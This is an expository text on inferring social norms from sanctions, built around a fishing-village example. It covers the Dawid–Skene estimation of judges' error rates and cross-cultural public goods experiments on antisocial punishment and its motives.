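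Something similar can happen in the village. Suppose there is no closed season, but hunger drives poor men out in April and bullies pick on poor men all year. Half of the poor owners and a tenth of the others lose their nets, whether or not they go out. If poor men make up 80% of the owners who go out and 20% of those who stay ashore, then 42% of the owners who go out lose their nets, compared with 18% of those who stay. The formula gives (0.42 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.29, almost the same figure as for the real rule.

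The newcomer could compare poor men who went out with poor men who stayed ashore. That removes this error, but the two groups may differ in other ways she has not thought of. According to Cheng, the best remedy is to manipulate the candidate cause oneself. If the newcomer had a boat, she could toss a coin each April morning to decide whether to take it out. Her poverty and unpopularity would then be the same, on average, on the days she went out and the days she stayed ashore. She might lose several nets during the experiment.

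Even with the coin, the newcomer cannot tell a closed season from retaliation. Suppose again that there is no closed season, but every boat that goes out in April takes fish from somebody's usual grounds, and the man who lost the fish cuts the boat's net with probability 0.3. The newcomer will find that 51% of owners who go out lose their nets, compared with 30% of those who stay ashore. She will correctly calculate that going out causes sanctions with a power of 0.3, but she will be wrong to infer a closed season. Observing more boats will not help her, because a closed season and retaliation predict the same figures.

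She has to compare cases with different victims and punishers. Some April boats may fish in open water that nobody claims. If these boats lose nets at the background rate of 30%, the formula gives an *e* of 0 for those trips, and she should suspect that the other nets were cut in retaliation for taking fish, not to enforce a rule against fishing in April. If they still lose nets at a rate of 51%, retaliation by a wronged owner of the water can't be the explanation. A rate of 40% would give an *e* of 0.14, and she might conclude that the village has a weak rule and that some fishermen also retaliate.

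The open-water test would mislead her if the rule were "do not fish another man's grounds", since a boat in open water does not break it. To test for that rule, she should keep the trespass the same and vary whose grounds are fished. If one man cuts trespassers' nets and the other owners tolerate trespassing, she has learned about his temper. If every owner responds, there may be a rule, or the owners may all be short-tempered. To tell these apart, she needs to see how people respond to a trespass when the fish taken were not theirs.

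The odds formula shows why a sanction from someone uninvolved is such strong evidence. He has fewer grudges against the target, so his background rate is lower. Suppose *b* is 0.3 for the wronged man and 0.05 for an uninvolved man. A cutting by the wronged man multiplies the odds by 1.7, as before. Uninvolved people probably also enforce less often, but even if their *e* is only 0.1, a cutting by one of them multiplies the odds by 2.9.

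### Learning which judges to trust

Villagers differ in how often they punish people who have done nothing wrong, so a separate background rate for each punisher would be better than a single rate for the whole village. The newcomer can't simply count each punisher's mistakes, because she is still trying to learn which acts are breaches.

The same difficulty arises in doctors' records, where several doctors may write down different answers about one patient and nobody may know the right one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. Their method relies on agreement, because two observers who judge independently and are usually right will agree more often than two who guess.

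Suppose that, of three judges, Ada gives the right verdict 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 60%, whether or not the act was a breach. Ada and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Ada and Carl agree 58% of the time, and Ben and Carl 56%. The newcomer can observe these three agreement rates without knowing any right answers, and she can calculate the three accuracies from them. The only other solution is that Ada is right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carl 40%. To rule that out, she has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

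Real judges may miss breaches at one rate and condemn innocent people at another, so Dawid and Skene gave each judge a separate error rate for each kind of case and reached the answer by correcting their estimates repeatedly. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carl all saw the same twenty acts, about half of them breaches, and each condemned some and let the rest pass. The newcomer proceeds as follows.

1. She guesses which acts were breaches, for example by taking the majority's verdict. This gives ten presumed breaches and ten presumed innocent acts.
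2. She counts each judge's verdicts against her guess. Ada condemned nine of the presumed breaches and one of the innocent acts, Ben eight and two, Carl six and five.
3. She uses these rates to reconsider every act. Ben and Carl condemned one act that Ada let pass. If it was a breach, that combination has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. If it was innocent, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. The act was therefore a breach with a probability of 0.048 / 0.138, or 35%, although the majority condemned it.
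4. She recounts the verdicts, treating that act as 0.35 of a breach and 0.65 of an innocent act, and the others likewise. Carl now appears to condemn 49% of breaches and 61% of innocent acts.
5. She repeats the reconsidering and recounting until the numbers settle.

Carl looked better at the start because his own vote had helped decide which acts counted as breaches. After one correction, he appears to target innocent people more often than guilty ones, so the newcomer has good reason to treat his net-cutting as noise or bullying.

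The procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe as slow but sure, is guaranteed only to improve on its starting point. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that it may settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall, so the initial guess matters. The procedure also often estimates that a judge is never wrong. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, consider error rates of exactly 0 or 1 implausible. In their version, the learner starts roughly as if she had already seen each judge give eight verdicts on each kind of case and get 60% of them right.

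### Why coordinated bullies defeat the method

The method assumes that judges err independently, given the truth of each case. Suppose Carl has two cousins who always give the same verdict as he does. There are now five judges, and Carl's family always has the majority. Carl condemned eleven of the twenty acts, so the newcomer initially guesses that those eleven were the breaches. Measured against that guess, Carl and his cousins have never made a mistake. Ada, the best judge in the village, appears to have condemned five of the eleven breaches and five of the nine innocent acts.

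Reconsidering the acts doesn't help, because the method now treats three judges as infallible and no amount of disagreement from Ada and Ben can change a verdict. A better initial guess wouldn't reliably fix this either, because "Carl is always right" fits the five records more closely than the truth does. If the judges were independent, three bad ones would be extremely unlikely to make the same mistakes every time.

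Hostile judges do much less damage when they don't coordinate. If a man regularly condemns the innocent and spares the guilty, a newcomer who has noticed the pattern can learn from his verdicts by reversing them. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports simulations in which up to 40% of the judges were adversarial. Dawid and Skene's method kept the lowest error of the three methods compared, while majority voting became much less accurate.

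The newcomer can look for signs of copying. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier work that detects copying among websites from the false statements they share and then gives copied statements less weight. Shared true statements are poor evidence of copying, since independent sources will agree on those anyway. In the village, the reasons people give are better evidence of copying than their verdicts. If Carl and his two cousins all say that the owner went out on the ninth of April, but the owner was at a funeral inland that day, the newcomer should count them as one witness.

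A few cases in which the newcomer already knows the truth would also help, because she could count mistakes directly. But she should not create such cases by assuming that one person is always right. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical measurement, point out that treating a senior clinician's diagnosis as always correct biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If the newcomer trusted the oldest fisherman completely, she would count his mistakes as mistakes by the people who had been right.

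The model also assumes that each judge has constant behaviour, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) puts it. But a man may be fair to most of the village and merciless to one family. His average error rate would then overstate his errors in most cases and greatly understate them in the cases that matter, those involving that family, so the learner should estimate a separate rate for the people he dislikes.

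Whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what the doctors believe, but a village has a closed season only because enough villagers hold people to it. If Carl's family grew to include nearly everyone, and its members came to expect this conduct of one another, their shared verdicts would no longer be mistaken. The newcomer cannot learn from the calculation when that has happened. She has to decide whose agreement makes a norm before she can count anyone's verdict as an error.

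## Public goods experiments in sixteen cities: when cooperators are punished

An experimenter who runs a public goods game can count how often players are punished for no good reason. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 university students in sixteen cities, from Boston to Muscat. The students were of similar age, came from middle-class families and usually didn't know one another, so differences between cities are less likely to reflect age or class.

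Each group played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without, and the students never learned who the others were or who had punished them.

### Where generosity was risky

Students in every city punished free riders, and the amount varied only a little between cities. The cities differed far more in how much students punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston hardly punished such people, while those in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh punished them heavily.

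Without a punishment stage, students in Muscat contributed an average of 10.0 tokens out of 20, slightly more than the 9.3 in Boston. With a punishment stage, the Boston average nearly doubled to 18.0, while the Muscat average was 9.9. Across the sixteen cities, those with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that one ranking of the cities was the exact reverse of the other.

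The punishment stage raised contributions in eleven cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five, chance could explain the change, and in Athens and Riyadh the average fell by 0.7 tokens. Earlier experiments of this design in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

Antisocial punishment probably wasn't the only cause of lower contributions in some cities. Students in the cities that later had the most of it already contributed less in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had received a fine. They may have expected the fines, or expected little from strangers. But even among groups in the same city that started at the same level, those with more antisocial punishment contributed less over the remaining nine rounds.

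Lucas and Malki (2013) report two opposite trends in different groups of cities, not a single trend across all sixteen, and they return to the argument in *Revisiting the Antisocial Punishment across Societies Experiment* (2018). A correlation between the sixteen city averages could hide such a split. The comparison within cities is better evidence that antisocial punishment discourages giving, although it too is an average and may not hold everywhere.

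Players who lost tokens had to guess why they had been punished. In all but one city, people who were punished after contributing less than their group's average gave more in the next round. But the increase per point of punishment was much smaller where antisocial punishment was common. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that low contributors there feared punishment for giving more, or felt less ashamed. Low contributors may also have found the punishment harder to interpret, since generous people in their group were losing tokens too.

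Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, compared each contribution with the group's median in that round. Players took 46% of their opportunities to punish someone below the median, 18% of those to punish someone above it, and 8% of those to punish someone exactly at it. About 29% of the opportunities involved someone below the median. An onlooker who saw only the fines and guessed that each person fined had given less than the median would therefore be right about 62% of the time. In another 22% of cases, the person fined had given more than the median.

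The previous section's formulas can be applied to these figures. People who had given enough were punished on about 12% of opportunities, which is the background rate. The causal power of a low contribution was therefore (0.46 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or 0.39, and a fine raised the odds that its target had given too little by a factor of nearly 4. In a city where players punished generous and stingy people equally often, the causal power would be zero and an onlooker could learn nothing from a fine about the target's contribution.

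The 8% also limits how much of the punishment could be noise. A reviewer had suggested to Eriksson and colleagues that some players might not have understood the punishment stage and punished without regard to contributions. Such players would punish median contributors as often as generous ones, so confusion could account for at most 8 of the 18 percentage points.

### Civic norms, courts and a failed prediction

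Herrmann and colleagues looked for features of the sixteen societies that might predict antisocial punishment. They measured norms of civic cooperation with survey questions about whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified, and the rule of law with an index covering contracts, the police, the courts and crime. In countries where people condemned such cheating more strongly, students punished free riders harder and cooperators less. Students also punished cooperators less where the rule of law was stronger, but their punishment of free riders did not differ significantly.

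A newcomer to a country where people distrust the courts has only weak grounds to expect a higher background rate of antisocial punishment. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus*, note that antisocial punishment also varies with national income, democracy, inequality and individualism. These features tend to occur together, and sixteen cities are too few to separate their effects. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, ask whether a habit of punishing cooperators might weaken the rule of law, or whether something else might produce both.

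Differences within a country can matter too, and a national average would not show them to the newcomer. Bryson and colleagues describe research by Lamba and Mace among the Pahari Korwa, a small minority in India. Antisocial punishment was less common in villages where more people from other cultures lived.

In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 360 students in a later experiment in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. The students played only one round with punishment, so nobody could take revenge for an earlier fine. Weber and colleagues expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, but found slightly less there than in the other two countries.

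Feuds may therefore explain some of the difference that Herrmann and colleagues found between places like Istanbul and Boston. They can't explain all of it, because earlier one-round experiments by Gächter and Herrmann found considerable antisocial punishment in Russia and hardly any in Switzerland. A punishment point also took two tokens from its target in Weber and colleagues' game, compared with three in the sixteen cities, so people in Weber's game had less incentive to use one against a generous person.

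The same experiment suggests that misuse is not the only reason punishment can fail to raise contributions. The punishment stage raised contributions in the United States and Britain but not significantly in Morocco or Turkey, although cooperators there were punished no more than elsewhere. Weber and colleagues attribute most of the difference in cooperation to American and British students expecting others to contribute more.

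### Whom the word "antisocial" covers

Besides Herrmann and colleagues' definition of antisocial punishment and Kuběna and colleagues' narrower one, economists use a third measure, *perverse punishment*, which counts only punishment of people who gave more than the group's average. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes*, mentions a reanalysis of the sixteen-city data that uses this measure.

The definitions can disagree about the same fine. Suppose four players contribute 5, 5, 14 and 20 tokens, an average of 11.

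| Who punishes whom | Target gave as much as the punisher or more | Target gave more than the average | Target gave the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player who gave 5 punishes the other who gave 5 | Yes | No | No |
| The player who gave 20 punishes the one who gave 14 | No | Yes | No |
| A player who gave 5 punishes the one who gave 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A player who gave 5 punishes the one who gave 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

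The first row matters most to a learner. A player who gives 5 and fines another for giving 5 is a hypocrite, but he may be enforcing a real norm that people should contribute. Bryson and colleagues found cases in which the lowest contributor punished the second-lowest, apparently to make the other player contribute more while he kept free riding. Herrmann and colleagues also found that in most cities antisocial punishers punished less when the target had given more, as one would expect if some of them wanted larger contributions.

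Some of what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment may therefore be evidence for the norm it seems to contradict. In the village, a man who gives hardly any fish to the common store may shout at a neighbour who gives equally little. The newcomer can learn the norm from what the man demands, even though the man doesn't follow it himself.

### People who punish in both directions

The difference between cities might mean that everyone in Muscat punishes cooperators a little, or that Muscat has more people who do it often. To find out which, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, analysed the sixteen-city data. They set aside the 17.7% of students who never punished and fitted a *finite mixture model* to the rest. This kind of model assumes that a population contains a few types of people and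 estimates how each type behaves and how common it is. The researchers don't assign people to types beforehand.

The model classified 52.0% of all the students as punishing only free riders and 30.3% as punishing both free riders and cooperators. The second type was more common in cultures with a lot of antisocial punishment. Both types punished free riders, which explains why free riders fared much the same everywhere.

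A simpler tally gives a similar picture. Suleiman and Samid (2021), in *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, sorted the same 1,120 students by whom they had punished. They counted 445 who punished only free riders, 395 who punished in both directions and 82 who punished only cooperators. Six cities show the range:

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Never punished | Punished only free riders | Punished cooperators |
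|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11% | 39% | 50% |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 11% | 23% | 66% |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10% | 12% | 79% |

*Contributions, out of 20 tokens, are from Herrmann and colleagues. The types are from Suleiman and Samid, and the last column includes people who also punished free riders. Percentages are rounded.*

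By this tally, 43% of all the students punished cooperators, compared with 30.3% in the mixture model. The model probably assigns people who did so only once or twice to the type that punishes free riders. A learner should do the same, because one odd fine in thirty opportunities is weak evidence about a person.

If she knows that a punisher fines only free riders, she can infer from his fine that the target gave less than he did. She learns much less from a fine by someone who also punishes people who gave more than he did. So she can learn something about contributions even in Athens if she keeps a separate record for each punisher, as Dawid and Skene's method does for judges. The mixture model in Bruhin and colleagues' 2019 working paper of the same title uses the same kind of calculation.

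A person's record predicts his later behaviour only roughly, so fifteen decisions are enough to form a suspicion but not to be sure. In the working paper, Bruhin and colleagues classified everyone once by the fifteen decisions of the first five rounds and again by those of the last five. About 76% stayed in the same type, but 62% would have done so if the two classifications had been unrelated. Of the students who seemed to punish in both directions in the first five rounds, 49% seemed to do so in the last five, compared with 13% of the others.

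Eriksson and colleagues found no support for trusting generous people as judges. Within a group, people who contributed more in the rounds without punishment were no more likely than others to punish low contributors. In each of the sixteen cities, people who often punished low contributors also tended, on average, to punish high contributors.

People who punish only low contributors in one situation may not do so in another. In a further experiment with 160 people in Sweden, Eriksson and colleagues had another group member decide each player's contribution. A high contribution helped the group at the expense of the player whose tokens it used. Among people who had earlier punished low contributions but never high ones, 60% punished someone for contributing a lot on their behalf, while only 37% punished someone for contributing too little.

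These people may have cared mainly about their own earnings all along. Or they may have thought that nobody should be generous with another person's money, which would be a different norm. In either case, the newcomer would be wrong to treat a man who reliably scolds stingy households as an authority on every question about the store.

### Revenge

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely explanation for the punishment of cooperators in most cities. Someone who loses tokens for contributing too little may want to retaliate. He doesn't know who fined him, but he can guess it was a cooperator.

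The researchers tested for revenge by checking whether people punished cooperators more after being punished in the previous round, controlling for what both sides had contributed. Across all sixteen cities combined, people did. The effect was clear in seven individual cities and weak in two. In six others it was positive but could have been chance, and in one it was slightly negative. Revenge may still have existed in these last seven cities, because a city's sample could be as small as forty students, which may have been too few to detect it.

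An effect in this test also doesn't prove that people wanted revenge. A fine may simply put people in a bad mood or make punishing seem normal. In a working paper, Bruhin and colleagues found that people who had just been punished tended to punish more in general, without singling out cooperators.

Suleiman and Samid ran a new experiment to test for revenge. Some participants stayed with the same partners and others played with strangers. People who had just been fined did not punish cooperators significantly more in either condition, though those playing with strangers did punish free riders more. Suleiman and Samid classified only 65 people in the same-partner condition and 113 in the stranger condition, so the results weaken the case for revenge without ruling out a modest effect.

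Better evidence comes from the first round, before anyone had a fine to avenge. Bryson and colleagues report that some players punished cooperators in that round. The students in Weber and colleagues' study also punished cooperators, although they played only one round. Revenge may increase antisocial punishment, but it can't be the only cause.

The newcomer can use the same test if she knows the order of events. She should suspect counter-punishment if the man who cut the net had lost his own the night before, but she needs another explanation if nobody had lost a net all year.

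### Status, resentment and equal earnings

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is aggression driven by competition for status. Where power brings large benefits and resources are scarce, a person may gain more by outranking his neighbours than by making the whole group richer. He can then get ahead by punishing any neighbour, including a generous one, if the fine costs the neighbour more than it costs him. Experiments that vary the price of punishment give this idea some support.

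Sylwester and colleagues also cite an experiment by Masclet and others in which players could express disapproval without taking away any money. Players reprimanded free riders but not cooperators, although they did punish cooperators when punishment took money away. The people who punished cooperators apparently wanted them to have less money, not to tell them they had done wrong.

But a player in the sixteen cities could not win a reputation by fining anyone, because the fines were anonymous. The status explanation therefore has to assume that people brought habits from outside into the laboratory or enjoyed coming out ahead even in secret. Bryson and colleagues also simulated how punishment might evolve on a computer, and found that antisocial punishment spread only if punishing directly benefited the punisher. They guess that this benefit is status, but the simulations would give the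 same result for any benefit of the same size.

People may also resent generous people for making them look bad, which the psychologist Benoît Monin called *do-gooder derogation*. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment by Parks and Stone in which Americans could vote to expel members from their group. They voted against the most selfish members, but also against those who gave a lot to the common pool and used little of it. Expelling a generous member brings no obvious material gain, so a desire for money explains these votes poorly. One proposed explanation is that people compared themselves with the generous member and did not want to live up to that standard.

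In most of the sixteen cities, the most generous people did not receive the most antisocial punishment, which suggests that resentment was not its main cause. Bryson and colleagues also found less antisocial punishment in groups where someone contributed everything. But a resentful minority may not show up in these averages. In the working paper by Bruhin and colleagues, people who punished in both directions punished a target more the further the target's contribution exceeded their own, while the others did the reverse.

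Christian Thöni, who worked on both the original study and the mixture model, proposed a different motive in a 2014 theoretical paper. People who dislike earning less than others may punish cooperators who have not paid to punish anyone. Suppose three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, so the three have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. One contributor spends two tokens on punishing the free rider, which leaves him with 22, less than the other two contributors. If he also spends two tokens on punishing each of them, all three end with 18. The other two contributed as much as he did, and he punishes them only because they did not pay to punish the free rider.

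This would explain why the same people often punish in both directions, but not why a free rider would punish only cooperators, since he already earns more than they do. It also doesn't fit an experiment by Houser and Xiao, described by Sylwester and colleagues, in which punishers paid one dollar and chose how much to take from someone who had divided a sum of money. Two-thirds of the punishments took more than equality required. That experiment did not involve punishing cooperators, so Thöni's motive may still drive punishment in public goods games, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

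If any of these explanations is right, the cutter acted out of ambition, pride or a dislike of falling behind, so the newcomer should not conclude from the generous man's cut net that the village disapproves of generosity.

### A norm against standing out

A generous person may also be breaking a rule. In *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment*, Irwin and Horne (2013) propose that people sometimes punish unusual behaviour because it is unusual, even when it benefits the group. In a laboratory experiment, they tested how a descriptive norm, meaning what people typically do, affected the punishment of generous and stingy people. The norm encouraged punishment of generous people but not of free riders. Perhaps people disapprove of free riding whatever others give, but see generosity as wrong only when others are giving less.

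Eriksson and colleagues' figures fit this account. Players punished median contributors least, and punished those below the median more than those above it. A group whose rule was "give about what the others give, and above all not less" would punish this way, but so would a group in which some members enforced contributions while others resented generosity, so the figures cannot show which explanation is right.

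The newcomer needs to know which it is, because cutting the net was legitimate enforcement only if it enforced a rule against standing out. Even then, she could misread the rule. Suppose most households give a fifth of their catch to the store, and the owner of the net gave half. She might conclude that nobody should give more than a fifth, when the rule may be to match one's neighbours. Under that rule, a household could safely give half once most others did.

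Expecting punishment is not enough to make a norm. Sylwester and colleagues report that in Gächter and Herrmann's one-round experiment, Swiss and Russian participants could predict how much antisocial punishment people would hand out. When punishment became possible, the Russians who had been giving the most reduced their contributions. They evidently knew that generosity was risky, but people can know a street is dangerous at night without thinking anyone ought to be robbed there. Bicchieri's account of social norms would also require them to believe that others thought generous people should give less. The sixteen-city experiment recorded students' behavior but didn't measure what they approved of.

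Stronger evidence of a norm comes from the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Sylwester and colleagues describe societies, mostly ones with strong customs of gift-giving, in which a few people rejected offers of more than half. A person who turns down 70 out of 100 loses 70 and costs the proposer only 30, so he can't be trying to end up with more money than the proposer. The suggested reason is that accepting a large gift would leave him indebted to the giver and lower in rank. His refusal may reflect a private worry about rank, but where everyone understands gifts this way, an excessive gift may also break a rule.

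The newcomer can best tell a norm from resentment by asking people who gained from the man's generosity and were not embarrassed by it. In the village, this might be a widow who has no boat, so she doesn't compete with the owner of the net, and who eats the fish he gives to the common store. If she says he deserved it because decent people don't show off, the village probably has a norm against showing off. If she is angry with the cutter, and only the households that gave least defend the cutter, those households probably resent the owner.

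## Experiments that isolate why people punish

Revenge, resentment and a dislike of falling behind can all lead to the same fine, so the sixteen-city records show who punished whom but not why. Experimenters can learn more by changing one feature of a game at a time. Someone enforcing a rule should care whether the target broke it, someone retaliating should care whether the target harmed him, and a competitor should care only whether the fine improves his position relative to the target's.

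### Fines that cost both sides the same

In most public goods experiments, a fine costs the target more than the punisher, so a spiteful player can get ahead of any other player by punishing them. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) removed this advantage for some of its participants, who were students in Zurich. They played once, anonymously, in groups of three, and each chose to cooperate or defect. Everyone earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected. A lone defector earned 44, and the two cooperators earned 24 each. Players could then pay to punish one another. For 120 of the students, each token spent took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. For another 93, each token spent took one token from the target, so a fine could not change the gap between punisher and target.

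At the second price, a competitor has no reason to punish, but an enforcer still has a reason to punish defectors, as does a cooperator who wants to get even with someone who exploited him.

| Who punishes whom | Fine costs the target more | Fine costs both the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punish defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punish cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punish defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
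| Defectors punish cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

*Share of players who punished, from Falk and colleagues.*

At the second price, only one of the 46 defectors punished anyone, but most cooperators still punished defectors. These cooperators took an average of 8.0 tokens from a defector, close to the 8.3 taken by punishing cooperators in the first group, although it cost them roughly 2.5 times as much.

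A higher price discourages anyone with a weak motive, so the defectors may have stopped because they had only a mild wish to hurt people, not because they could no longer get ahead. The cooperators' behaviour is easier to interpret. They could not have been trying to close the gap between themselves and the defector, because no fine could do that. Falk and colleagues call their motive "retaliation", meaning a desire to harm people who acted unfairly. That description fits both a victim getting even and someone upholding a rule. The experiment cannot separate the two, because every cooperator who faced a defector was also his victim.

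A learner can still use these figures to judge whether the target of a fine defected. At the first price, a fine from a cooperator multiplies the odds that its target defected by about 10 (68.5 / 6.8), while a fine from a defector multiplies them by only 1.2. These players had decided in advance whom they would punish in each possible case. Another 102 students decided after seeing what the others had done, and among them a defector's fine multiplied the odds by 2.9, though that figure rests on only 23 defectors. Eriksson and colleagues found no comparable advantage for generous players in the sixteen cities, so a learner should not assume that people who keep a rule always punish the right targets.

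She should also notice how much the person imposing a sanction loses by it. Cutting a net takes a minute and may keep its owner from fishing for weeks, so it suits a man who wants to get ahead of a rival. Raihani and Bshary list several other experiments in which people very rarely punished cooperators when a fine cost both sides the same amount. A villager who loses as much as the person he punishes probably isn't trying to get ahead.

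### Thieves who stay poorer than their victims

Free riders cost other people money and end up richer than them, so people who punish free riders may be objecting to the loss or to the inequality. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated these motives in an online game with 560 people. One player started with 70 cents and a partner with 10, 30 or 70. The partner could steal 20 cents, and the victim could then pay 10 cents to take 30 away from the thief. A theft always left the victim with 50 cents, but left the thief with 30, 50 or 90.

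Victims should have punished all three kinds of thief about equally if they wanted to enforce a rule against stealing or to get even, but only the thief with 90 cents if they minded falling behind. Only that thief received significantly more punishment than a partner who stole nothing, and Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that victims objected to the inequality and not to the loss. Punishment was uncommon, with about 24% of victims punishing a thief and 12% of players punishing a partner who had taken nothing. The experiment had an average of 47 potential punishers in each of six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the loss itself.

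Later work largely contradicted this finding. *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) reported that people did not reliably punish a player who created inequality without costing anyone anything. They responded mainly to costs, and inequality was secondary. Raihani and McAuliffe then joined two colleagues in a larger, preregistered experiment with 2,426 Americans, published as *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (2021). Members of the team emphasised the weaker motive in The Conversation's *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, writing that unfairness alone can upset people enough to make them punish whoever benefited.

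The 2021 experiment was more than four times the size of the first, so losses probably matter more than Raihani and McAuliffe originally thought. Envy remains a possible motive whenever the target is better off than the punisher. If a rich man in the village punishes a poor one for stealing a fish, the newcomer can rule out envy but not revenge.

### Fines the target never hears about

A person who punishes to teach a lesson needs the target to know about the punishment. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people would also pay for punishment that the target would never discover.

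The experimenters let a punisher and a bystander each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee, and multiplied the money by a number from two to six. The trustee then returned nothing, a quarter or half of one player's money, while a computer decided how much the other player got back. The punisher received five more francs and could spend them to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent. In some games, a letter told the trustee about the punishment. In others, the trustee was not told and could not work it out, because he did not know how much money he had originally received.

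Someone who wants to deter selfishness would punish a trustee who returns nothing, but only if the trustee will know about the punishment. Someone who wants selfish people to suffer would punish him either way. Someone competing with the trustee would also punish him either way, even when a computer made the decision, because the trustee ends up just as rich.

The 111 men who played the punisher punished selfish trustees even in secret, and they punished more when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had. They did this both when they had lost the money themselves and, less strongly, when only the bystander had. They also punished more often and spent more when the trustee would find out. Many people apparently want wrongdoers to suffer and to know why, though Crockett and colleagues point out that telling someone about a punishment may itself be a way of hurting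 him.

The secret fines could not have changed the trustee's behaviour. When the victim was the bystander rather than the punisher, the fines were not retaliation for a personal loss either. But punishers still mainly fined people who had broken a norm by betraying someone's trust. A sanction can therefore be good evidence of a norm even if the punisher isn't trying to uphold it.

A few men fined trustees who had returned half, the most that the game allowed. They spent no more on these fines when the trustee would find out about them. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the men wanted to harm the trustees rather than tell them that cooperation was wrong. There were too few of these fines to be sure, but the newcomer could apply the same idea by asking whether anybody told the generous man what he had done wrong.

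Hiding a punishment is different from hiding who imposed it. Raihani and Bshary describe an experiment in which people in groups that could expel members paid to conceal that they had punished. A punisher may want the target to know about the punishment but not who imposed it, for fear of retaliation or expulsion.

Asking punishers about their motives gave mixed results. Men who said they had wanted to deter selfishness did spend more on punishment when the trustee would find out (correlation 0.42). Few admitted to wanting retribution, and the men's answers about it had almost no relation to how much they punished selfish trustees in secret (correlation 0.02). If the net-cutter says he only wanted to teach the owner a lesson, he may also have wanted retribution.

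### Punishing the punisher

In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis published a public goods experiment in which players learned who had punished them and could punish them back. An enforcer should use this option against people who punish unfairly, while a retaliator should use it against anyone who punished him, even if he deserved it. Players did retaliate, cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation then broke down.

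Raihani and Bshary report that retaliation is common across later experiments when targets know or can guess who punished them. They also report that most experiments in which punishment is associated with more cooperation prevent retaliation, either by hiding the punisher's identity or by reshuffling the groups after every round. In an outdoor village, people can see who punished them and will meet that person again, so they can retaliate.

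Fear of retaliation can hide a real norm. Suppose that if there is a closed season, villagers cut a mild-mannered man's net three times in ten when he fishes in April, but a violent man's only once in twenty. By the earlier formula, an uncut net multiplies the odds of a closed season by 0.7 if its owner is mild-mannered and by 0.95 if he is violent, so the violent man's uncut net is hardly evidence against one. If somebody does cut the violent man's net, the newcomer learns a good deal, because a bully looking for an easy victim would have chosen someone else.

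### Strangers who pay to intervene

If people punish to retaliate, a third party should do nothing, because he has suffered no harm to avenge. If they punish to enforce rules, he should punish a breach. If they punish to compete, he should punish when he envies the target or can improve his position relative to the target's.

In 2004, Fehr and Fischbacher had one player split a sum of money with another, who had no say, while a third player watched and could pay to punish the first. Most watchers punished players who kept more than half, and they punished more when the split was more unequal. Fehr and Fischbacher took this as evidence that people will pay to enforce fairness norms even when a breach has not affected them, although victims punished more harshly than watchers did.

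The psychologists Eric Pedersen, Michael McCullough and their colleagues doubt that strangers are so public-spirited. Raihani and Bshary report that Pedersen's group found a third party's envy of the unfair player predicted punishment better than outrage on the victim's behalf. The group also argues that people who decide in advance, by imagining an unfair act, overestimate how angry it would make them. The available choices may matter too, because a bystander in a village can complain, walk away or comfort the victim, while a player in the laboratory can often only punish or do nothing.

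*Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) offers a different self-interested explanation, that people punish someone who mistreats a stranger because he may later mistreat them. In the first experiment, 55% of 119 participants paid to punish a player who kept all of a $10 stake. Before deciding on a punishment, participants guessed how much that player would give up to benefit the victim and how much he would give up to benefit them. The two guesses were nearly the same, and participants who expected worse treatment for themselves punished more.

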